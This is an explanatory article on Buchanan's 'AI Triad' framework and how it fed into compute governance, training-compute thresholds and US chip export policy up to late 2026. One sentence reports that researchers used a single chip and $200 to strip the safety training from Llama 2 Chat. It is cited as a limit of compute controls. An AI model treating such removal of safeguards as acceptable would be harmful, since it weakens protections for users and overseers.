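# The AI Triad: Ben Buchanan's framework of data, algorithms and computing power

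## What does the AI triad paper argue?

The AI triad divides modern artificial intelligence into three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Computing power, or "compute", means the chips that train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation those chips perform. The name comes from Ben Buchanan's August 2020 paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. Buchanan wrote it for officials who have to make decisions about AI but lack technical training. He argued that each input comes with its own policy tools, so a government's AI strategy will depend on which input it considers most important.

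Buchanan came to AI from studying hacking between states. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, lists him from this period as an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service who wrote *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He also directed the Cybersecurity and AI Project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the paper. Georgetown had only recently opened CSET, in January 2019, to give policymakers nonpartisan analysis, and the center's staff planned to spend their first two years on AI and advanced computing, according to the front matter of another CSET report, Tim Hwang's *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020).

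Buchanan argued that officials who do not understand AI will be slow to see how it can help with the problems they care about. They may also miss what it cannot yet do and so overlook faults such as hidden bias, which he thought needed remedies from policy as well as engineering.

### The sentence and its parts

Buchanan summarizes the subject in 13 words: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He writes that this sentence contains everything a policymaker needs to know, which slightly overstates the case, since he spends much of the paper explaining it.

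Buchanan first defines machine learning by contrasting it with the earlier approach of expert systems, in which programmers write human knowledge into the machine as explicit rules. His example of an expert system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied heavily on knowledge from grandmasters that engineers had programmed in. In machine learning, developers instead build a system that works out its own way of doing the task. Buchanan discusses only deep learning, the dominant kind, which relies on neural networks.

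An algorithm is a set of instructions for processing information, and Buchanan uses the word broadly enough to take in a model's design and the method of training it. He sorts learning algorithms into three classes:

- Supervised learning works from labelled examples. Developers show the system thousands of aerial photographs marked "vehicle" or "no vehicle", and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels.
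- Unsupervised learning has no labels to work from. The system looks for clusters and patterns in unsorted data, as when an advertiser divides customers into groups that nobody defined in advance.
- Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards whatever earned the reward. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, by playing against itself.

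All three can run on a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. During training, a program measures how wrong the network's output was, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training produces a long list of weights. An engineer can read every one and still be unable to explain why the network mistook a particular truck for a missile launcher. Buchanan counts this opacity among AI's structural flaws, and it matters most to the readers he was addressing, since they might have to answer for a targeting decision.

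Buchanan's main point about data is that a supervised system cannot learn a fact or pattern that is missing from its training data. A network trained only on photographs of tanks in deserts cannot be relied on to find one in snow. A dataset therefore has to be representative as well as large, and if the records contain old prejudices, the system will reproduce them. A student's summary of the paper, *the ai triad and what it means for national security*, highlights the phrase "money laundering for bias", which means that prejudice in the records comes out looking like a machine's neutral finding.

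Buchanan also rejects the inference, common in 2020, that China's large population and weaker privacy protections must give it the lead in AI. Data is specific to its application, so a billion shopping records will not help a navy recognise a submarine. New algorithms can also reduce the need for collected data. AlphaZero, for example, needed no records of human play because it learned from games it generated itself, though this required a great deal of compute.

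Buchanan thinks compute is the input that policy analysts overlook. To show its importance, he cites Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who described a "bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. Sutton observed that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but general methods that can use more and more computation eventually do better. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' cleverness matters less than they hoped. It also suggests that compute gets less attention than it should partly because people prefer to credit ideas for progress rather than bigger machines.

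Sutton's first example is the 1997 chess match, which he and Buchanan explain differently. Buchanan presents Deep Blue as a triumph of knowledge put in by hand, while Sutton says it won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Both are partly right, since Deep Blue combined expert knowledge with very fast hardware. But Buchanan's account makes the break between the old paradigm and the new one look cleaner than it was, because compute already contributed much to AI's performance before machine learning took over.

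Buchanan takes his measure of compute growth from OpenAI, the company that later built GPT-3. In "AI and Compute" (2018), its researchers estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, a pace that would have produced only a six- or sevenfold rise from 2012 to 2017. Where they could, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications that each published design required. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips had run at about a third of their rated speed. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, a small error next to a 300,000-fold rise. The estimate covers only the results that used the most compute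 each year, and OpenAI noted that important advances were still coming from modest amounts of compute.

### The GPT-3 example

Buchanan uses GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, to show how the inputs work together. According to Buchanan, the engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to around 540GB of human writing, which served as the data. The algorithm had around 175 billion learned parameters (the weights described above) and predicted which word would come next. The engineers then ran it for days on high-performance computers, where it performed "quadrillions of calculations".

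OpenAI's technical account, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), bears out the outline, with some differences in the figures. It puts the filtered web text at 570GB, to which the engineers added books and Wikipedia. That is a small discrepancy. The phrase about quadrillions is much further off. OpenAI reports about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations every second, kept up for a whole day. Multiplied out:

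3,640 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

The training run took roughly 300 million quadrillion calculations. Buchanan gives specific figures for the data and the algorithm, but only a true but vague phrase for compute, the input he thinks his readers neglect.

He also credits the engineers with "a clever algorithm", but the example fits Sutton's lesson better. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was more than 100 times as large. Both descend from the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The idea took little compute to test. By OpenAI's estimate, the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, and GPT-3 used about 40,000 times as much. Most of what was new in GPT-3 was the amount of compute and data OpenAI used to train it.

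GPT-3 does not fit neatly into the three classes of algorithm either. It learns from right answers, as a supervised system does, but no person has to label the data, because the right answer is the next word of the text. Researchers usually call this self-supervised learning, and it lets developers use ordinary, unlabeled writing as training data.

Buchanan states that GPT-3 wrote some text "that 88 percent of readers thought was convincingly human". That figure is for a single news article written by GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers took headlines and subtitles from 25 real news stories, had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, and asked people to judge whether a human or a machine had written what they were reading. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* identifies the article that readers found hardest to judge, a report on a split in the United Methodist Church. Only 12 percent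 of judgments on it were correct, and the other 88 percent were that a human had written it.

Across all the articles, readers judged correctly about 52 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 percent. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers also showed them articles from a deliberately bad model, and accuracy on those was about 86 percent. Buchanan's "some text" is strictly accurate, but most people would take 88 percent to be GPT-3's typical score. The 52 percent average supports his argument at least as well, because it means readers could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones.

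### From inputs to policy levers

The second half of Buchanan's paper is about which policy levers governments should use, depending on which input matters most. A policy lever here is any tool a government can use to change the supply or use of an input.

Suppose algorithms matter most. People invent algorithms, and few people can invent good ones, so the contest is over talent. The levers are visa rules that let foreign-born researchers come and stay, education that produces more researchers at home, and retraining for workers who are already in other jobs. They act at very different speeds. A change in visa rules can bring in a trained researcher within months, while a school curriculum takes a decade or more to have any effect. (Some later writers would make talent an input in its own right. Buchanan reaches it through algorithms.)

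If data matters most, Buchanan looks first to what the government already holds. Public bodies have medical records, satellite images and other collections that no company could easily assemble, and officials can open some of them to researchers. To protect privacy, he supports techniques that let a system learn from records without exposing the individuals in them. He also considers limiting other countries' access to certain kinds of data. This is hard to reconcile with his view that data is useful only for the application it fits. On that view, a general restriction would achieve little, and officials would need to know which datasets serve which military or intelligence purposes before they could usefully withhold any.

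To widen access to compute at home, a government can buy computing time for researchers or build facilities for them, since large training runs cost more than most universities can pay. Abroad, it can use export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods to other countries. Buchanan has in mind both the specialised chips that speed up machine learning and the equipment for manufacturing them. A rival cannot train large systems now without the chips, and will struggle to make its own later without the equipment. Buchanan was writing two years before the US government imposed broad controls of both kinds on China.

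Buchanan does not choose between these alternatives. In his conclusion he treats the ranking of the three inputs as an academic question and expects nations to compete in all of them. He also warns that chip controls could backfire by spurring China to build up its own chip industry. A Chinese firm that can no longer buy American chips becomes a customer for a Chinese supplier, and Beijing has one more reason to pay for that supplier's factories.

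The argument has a gap because its conditional recommendations are useful only to someone with a view of which input matters most, and the conclusion sets that question aside. An official with a fixed budget gets a good list of options but no rule for dividing money among them. One could answer that no rule was available in 2020 and that, as Buchanan himself holds, the order of importance shifts as the technology changes. That seems fair, but it means officials can use the triad to organise a strategy and need other evidence to choose one.

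Buchanan's warning that controls may help to create a Chinese chip industry also counts against one influential reading of the paper. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of US policy on AI and chips, presents him as arguing that compute gave the United States a "uniquely durable" advantage and that data was "overvalued and overhyped" as a choke point. The claim about data fits his doubts about China's supposed lead. The claim about compute fits less well, because his warning implies that the advantage may not last. He did press the case for compute harder in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which CSET promoted with the remark that compute is "often overlooked".

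### Where the division came from

Buchanan says that computer scientists had long used the three-part division. OpenAI's 2018 analysis opens with the same three factors: algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training. Its researchers concentrated on compute because they could count it, whereas progress in algorithms and data is hard to track. By the autumn of 2020 the division was common in defence circles as well. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, attributed the revival of AI since 2006 to the same combination of plentiful data, faster learning algorithms and more powerful computers.

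Policymakers had also seen parts of the triad before. In June 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a primer that compared data to the coal and oil of earlier industrial revolutions and listed data and computing resources among the assets that could shift the balance of power between nations (CNAS, 2018). OpenAI's researchers had already based a policy proposal on one of the inputs, suggesting that governments increase funding for academic AI research because compute was making some of it so expensive.

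Buchanan's contribution is therefore narrower than the paper's later reputation might suggest. He gave the division a short name and explained it to national security officials in a paper brief enough that they might read it. More importantly, he considered what a government could do about each input. OpenAI had treated compute as something to measure, while Buchanan's paper also treats it as something a government can supply to its own researchers and withhold from a rival.

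## Why did computing power become the favoured policy lever?

Buchanan's paper doesn't rank the three inputs, but he put compute first in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published the same month, August 2020. He wrote that policymakers already paid plenty of attention to data and algorithms, and that China did well in both. He argued that policymakers treated compute as a dull commodity, although it was the input in which the United States and its allies had a structural advantage.

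### The case for putting compute first

Buchanan argued that progress in AI halts without fast processors, and that the United States and its allies can restrict who gets them because they dominate the supply. To show that compute limits progress, he returned to the example of GPT-3 and gave a figure for its computing power, where his paper is vague about the amount. Without that much computing power, he wrote, GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless.

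Chip production was expensive and concentrated in a few countries. A new chip factory cost over $20 billion, and some of the machines inside it cost more than $100 million each. American companies dominated the software for designing chips, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held more than 90 percent of the market for chip-making equipment. China had been trying to build a chip industry since 1977, yet it still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced there.

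The GPT-3 example does not show that compute matters more than the other inputs, because GPT-3 would have been just as useless without its data or its algorithm. The ranking depends on supply. A government that wants to hold a rival back needs only one input that the rival cannot do without and cannot get elsewhere, even if another input contributes more to progress. On this reading, the essay and the paper are compatible, because compute comes first as a means of pressure, whatever its technical importance.

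Buchanan qualified the argument by repeating the paper's warning that controls could help China build its own chip industry, and he thought the controls might therefore have "diminishing marginal returns". He considered equipment a more promising target because China was less likely to be able to develop it alone, but warned that time to act was probably running out. He also wanted the United States to strengthen its own chip industry.

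### From rivalry to compute governance

Other researchers cared who held the chips because they worried about reckless or malicious use of powerful AI by anyone. They developed what they called compute governance, which uses access to AI chips, or information about them, to influence who builds and runs AI systems, and how.

Lennart Heim was one of the first to set out the idea. In *Compute governance and conclusions*, Heim (2021) argued that compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, and that the aim should be to restrict access for less cautious developers. The post was part of a series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, which Heim described as exploratory and based on about 300 hours of work. It cites two other researchers, Anderljung and Carlier, for the features that make compute governable. One of Heim's two mentors worked at CSET, which had published Buchanan's paper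 the year before, but this does not show that Heim took the argument from Buchanan.

The triad soon became the usual way to introduce the subject. Heim's reading list for newcomers, also titled *Transformative AI and Compute*, lists Buchanan's paper first in its section on compute as an input to AI. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute titled a podcast episode *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad*. A few months later, Wiblin and Harris (2023) referred to "the classic triad" in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* without naming Buchanan.

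Heim argued for focusing on compute without claiming that it was the most important of the three inputs. When Schneider, who credited Buchanan with popularising the triad, asked him in *AI Compute 101* about their relative importance, Heim replied that the debate was unsettled. He said somebody should focus on compute even if it was only a third of the story, because AI cannot run without it and researchers could measure its growth far more easily than that of data or algorithms. He also thought that few organisations would need watching. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he guessed that fewer than 100 in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time.

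### Four properties of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. Its 19 authors came from institutions including OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They cite Buchanan for the triad and add human capital as the basis of all three inputs, since people have to produce the data, algorithms and chips and run the training. They then rate each input, by judgement rather than measurement, on four properties that would make it easier to govern.

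| Input | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Concentrated supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

*Detectability* means that outsiders can find the input. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips is estimated to draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centre housing it needs permits and a large power supply. By contrast, the 570GB of filtered web text behind GPT-3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a published algorithm takes up even less space. However, an operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds one still does not know which models it holds.

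An input is *excludable* if someone can keep others from using it. Chips are excludable because their owner can disconnect them. They are also rivalrous, which means that nobody else can use the capacity one user's calculation occupies. A dataset can serve any number of users at once, and although its owner can keep it private, nobody can recall the copies after it leaks. A published algorithm is at least as hard to contain, because readers can write it out again from memory. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

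*Supply chain concentration* means that few companies can produce the input. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the finest patterns onto chips, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. By contrast, anyone with a web crawler can start collecting a dataset, and any group with capable researchers can develop a new algorithm.

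*Quantifiability* means that people can measure the input. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed and memory. They can also count the words in a dataset, but the count doesn't distinguish textbooks from spam. An algorithm has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure an improvement by how much compute it saves.

GPT-3 shows how the counting works. A language model performs about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, a token being a word or part of one. Roughly two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

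6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Buchanan's essay gives almost the same total, expressed as 3,640 quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. That figure comes from OpenAI, which used the same formula, so it is not an independent check.

A regulator could use the hardware as an independent check. Sastry and colleagues put the top speed of an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves 30 percent of it. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so their records would show whether a customer had rented that much computing time.

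### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help governments in three ways. The first is *visibility*, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies could report very large training runs, and chipmakers could enter every sale of an AI chip in an international registry. A data-centre operator may be able to tell what kind of work a customer is doing without reading any files, because a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while one used for training mostly reads data stored on site.

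*Allocation* is the ability to influence who builds what, and when. A government could subsidise compute for defensive work such as cybersecurity, or set some aside for poorer countries. It could also slow the whole field by limiting chip production, or by buying up the leading chips and releasing them gradually. Both methods have serious drawbacks, according to the paper. A production limit would raise prices, and a chip reserve would give its managers a great deal of power.

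*Enforcement* is the ability to make developers follow the rules. A cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks them. Engineers might also build chips that cannot link into large clusters, that stop working when a licence expires, or that start a big training run only after several parties have approved it. The authors call such built-in controls highly speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which of the measures here would be desirable.

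Supporters of regulating computing power prefer to act before a model is trained because a finished model is much harder to control. A copy can run on relatively few chips, and a thief can take the weights without taking any hardware.

The paper concedes that monitoring computation could expose private information and trade secrets, and that whoever controls large amounts of compute gains political power. It therefore proposes exempting consumer hardware. It estimates that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. This exemption would help protect ordinary users' privacy but do much less to limit the concentration of power, because the chips that remain under control are the ones that matter most.

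Some dangerous systems may also need too little compute for such controls to catch them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than GPT-3. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The case for compute governance is therefore strongest for large general-purpose models. Even that case may weaken as algorithms become more efficient, and Wiblin and Harris suggested that the approach might remain useful for only a decade or two.

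### When models use more compute to answer

A training-compute threshold is perhaps the simplest policy to come out of this work. A regulator picks a number of operations and examines the models whose training exceeds it. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim presented thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny rather than the sole basis for regulation. Even as a trigger, a threshold is useful only if training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do.

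That became less certain in late 2024, when OpenAI released a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model can do better on a hard question, with no further training, if it uses more compute to answer it (inference compute). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The smaller model would fall below the European Union's training threshold of 10²⁵.

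In an earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". By October he thought that it complicated thresholds but did not necessarily mean abandoning them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models are still likely to use a lot of it.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's worry against benchmark scores in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty built on training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla found that more training compute goes with higher scores at any given amount of inference, and that extra inference eventually stops helping. He estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25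 times as much inference to compensate. The post's worked example gives a lower figure of about 14 times. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP achieved with 111,300.

Both rates are close to Ord's example, which supposed that cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 would take 10,000 times the inference. The higher rate gives roughly 16,000 times and the lower roughly 3,000. The disagreement is about whether a small model can keep improving for that long. So far small models seem to level off, but Ruiloba Portilla also finds that newer models can generally use more tokens before levelling off.

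Most of these comparisons pool models from different companies and years, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from other improvements. A cleaner test in the same post compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger one scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark.

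In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) goes further than Ord and says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, but still considers thresholds useful for a first screening. Ansari also objects that existing thresholds ignore inference, and *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies the same loophole. The thresholds do ignore inference, but Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

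One proposed repair is to measure both. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability by a weighted sum of two logarithms:

capability ≈ *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

Ruiloba Portilla's 25-fold estimate would make *a* about 1.4 times *b*. But the formula has no plateau, so it would overrate a small model with an enormous inference budget. It would also be awkward as a legal test, because a developer can report a model's training compute before release, while inference varies by user and question.

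Developers and users still need chips for inference, so access to compute remains valuable, but its use becomes harder to monitor. Ord points out that inference can take place across many smaller sites, whereas training benefits from having the chips in one data centre. Monitoring the largest sites would then reveal less, and export controls and checks on cloud customers would also be less effective.

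### Uses outside security policy

The triad is also used in teaching. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made Buchanan's paper the first episode in its series of audio readings and included it in the audio series for its governance course, *AI Safety Fundamentals*. Applicants to its *Technical AI Safety* course should already understand that data, algorithms and compute drive AI development.

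*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the framework for almost the opposite purpose from Buchanan's essay. It examines how low- and lower-middle-income countries could pay for their own AI capacity. It cites Buchanan as well as Sastry and colleagues, and turns the three inputs into pillars for investment, without giving compute priority. A country needs all three inputs to build its own AI, although a rival can hold it back by withholding just one.

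The paper divides investment in each pillar into three stages. For compute, a government first builds basic infrastructure such as a national data centre, mainly with public loans and grants. It then makes the centre more efficient, perhaps with a mix of public and private money, and finally expands and specialises it with more private capital. Commercial investors have little reason to invest at the start, when the centre has no revenue or track record.

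Velasco and colleagues also compared nine international funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, and drew five principles for an AI fund: independent governance, predictable finance, clear measures of results, local ownership and safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, no contributor would hold more than 20 percent of the votes, donors would renew their funding every three to five years, and each country would write its own investment plan.

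The paper leaves the development of human capital for separate study, which is a large omission for a country that may have the money for a data centre but few people to run it. It also describes the framework as untested, and reports finding no published research that establishes the order in which a poorer country should invest in data, algorithms and compute.

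## Did the framework shape US policy?

Buchanan joined the White House staff in 2021. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to AI chips and to the machines that make them, much as he had suggested two years earlier. There is good evidence that Buchanan and several like-minded colleagues took the paper's reasoning about compute into government and worked on the controls, but little evidence that the paper caused the policy. The Biden administration's other AI measures also resemble the paper's recommendations, though many other people were recommending the same things.

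### From the think tank to the White House

Buchanan was director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and then White House Special Advisor for AI until January 2025. He described the origin of the chip controls in a public interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), transcribed in *International AI Policy* (2024). He gave a fuller account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (January 2026).

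Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of the importance of compute between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws, the measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. GPT-3 gave him more evidence that investing heavily in compute worked. He arrived at the White House with a small group who shared this view, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, and they spent 2021 and 2022 putting the export controls in place. He recalled that at one meeting someone addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and said that he had worked out the theory but the government was dealing with practice.

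The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials and gave a similar account. At CSET, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the administration, as had McGuire and CSET's former head, Jason Matheny. They had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Several former officials described Chhabra, not Buchanan, as a key architect of the policy, because he secured the cooperation of the departments involved. WIRED also traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

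The other accounts agree with Buchanan about who did the work and when. This corroboration matters because he has an interest in the story. He is proud of the controls, and he told ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for tighter ones.

### The paper's own part

The evidence that the paper itself shaped policy is much weaker. When Allen mentioned "The AI Triad" as proof that Buchanan had cared about compute before taking office, Buchanan cited his *Foreign Affairs* essay instead. He cited the essay again in the ChinaTalk interview. That makes sense, because the essay, unlike the paper, puts compute first. He also said that many of his colleagues had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, so he does not present it as his own discovery.

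The US government had also begun using chip controls against China before the paper came out. According to The Wire China, the first Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. This achieved little, since suppliers could argue that goods made abroad were not American exports. In 2020 officials stopped TSMC from selling chips to Huawei by using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made anywhere with American technology. They also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's most advanced machines.

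McGuire came to the policy by another route. He led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. He told The Wire China that he and his colleagues saw a choke point in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown there were legal tools to exploit it. The commission recommended export controls in 2021. Allen considers the commission and CSET the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

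Someone who studied only the supply chain could therefore have arrived at the same policy without comparing chips with data and algorithms. The order of events also suggests this, since the White House group began with chipmaking equipment and then extended that work into a plan to restrict AI chips.

By the summer of 2022, Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with large military exercises, which one former official said created an "enabling environment" for the controls. Given all this, the controls would probably have come without the paper, though it is harder to say whether they would have come so early or covered AI chips so broadly if the people involved had been different.

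### The official reasons

In public, the administration justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, both of which use the same chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this justification was entirely true and that the controls made sense without any assumption about very powerful AI. Allen agrees about the facts, and said Chinese procurement records show that the country's military was using American chips, including in its nuclear weapons programme.

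But Allen pointed out that officials only have to give a reason that satisfies the law, not all their reasons. He asked Buchanan whether he had advanced general-purpose AI in mind in 2022. Buchanan replied that he had believed it was important since before he joined the government, but declined to speak for his colleagues. Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition.

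These accounts are hard to choose between because the chip controls suited several motives at once, which also helped win support for them inside government. An official worried only about nuclear weapons, for example, could have backed the controls without accepting anything Buchanan had written about AI.

### How the measures match the inputs

The October 2022 controls are the closest match to the paper, which had proposed acting on both chips and equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. They also covered chip-design software, chipmaking equipment and the American parts that China would need to build such equipment itself. Lawfare noted that officials would presume against granting licences for the chips, whereas the Trump administration had let Huawei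 and SMIC buy some older technology.

The technical details of the 2022 rule did not come from the framework, and they needed correcting. The rule applied to chips that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon designed two versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800, as Fortune (2023) reported. Slower connections hinder training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but do not slow the calculations on each chip.

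In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned both versions. The revised rule also used a measure called performance density, which compares a chip's processing power with its size. Buchanan said he would have used that measure from the start. The revision was also a compromise between departments. Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the White House and the other agencies refused.

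President Biden's executive order on AI, also issued in October 2023, covered all three inputs. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. The order also directed agencies to make visas easier to get for AI specialists, to start a pilot programme giving researchers access to compute, and to fund work on techniques that protect privacy when systems learn from personal data. Buchanan's paper had recommended versions of these last three measures.

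This overlap is striking, but it is weak evidence of influence. OpenAI's researchers had proposed public funding for academic compute in 2018, and employers had long wanted easier visas for skilled workers. The reporting threshold draws more on compute governance than on the paper. Much of the order, including its provisions on healthcare, hiring and housing, has no counterpart in the paper.

The National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which Buchanan helped to write, set out how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Allen thought it finally stated the belief in the importance of computing power that was implicit in the 2022 controls, and that stating it earlier might have helped persuade allies. Buchanan was doubtful, pointing to a September 2022 speech in which national security advisor Jake Sullivan had already named computing power as a field where the United States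 needed the largest possible lead. The speech is probably the clearest sign that the group's view had reached senior officials before the controls came out.

### What survived the change of government

The group left office in January 2025, and what happened next is a rough test of how much the policy depended on them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day, ending the reporting threshold. In May the Commerce Department rescinded the "AI diffusion" rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that Biden's officials had issued in their last days in office. The administration also closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped design the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers those controls, lost at least 30 percent of its export-control staff, according to The Wire China.

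Most of the chip controls stayed in place, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended extending them to more components of chipmaking equipment. But the White House used them differently. In 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts had estimated H20 shipments to China at $12 billion in 2024. By August the administration had reversed the ban in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

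It then went further with the H200, a much stronger chip. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

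David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended a looser policy by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Like Buchanan, he treated chips as a source of national power, but he wanted to sell more of them. Both sides accept that compute matters, so the triad cannot settle their disagreement.

The policy tightened again in November 2026. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive announced, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped. Two days later, a new rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries without importing them. Data centres now need a licence to provide significant compute to companies based in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU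 Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Smuggling is the other large gap. In 2024 Buchanan told Allen that weak enforcement would threaten the strategic logic of the whole policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December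 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). According to CSET, members of both parties have also proposed legislation to restrict chip exports to China.

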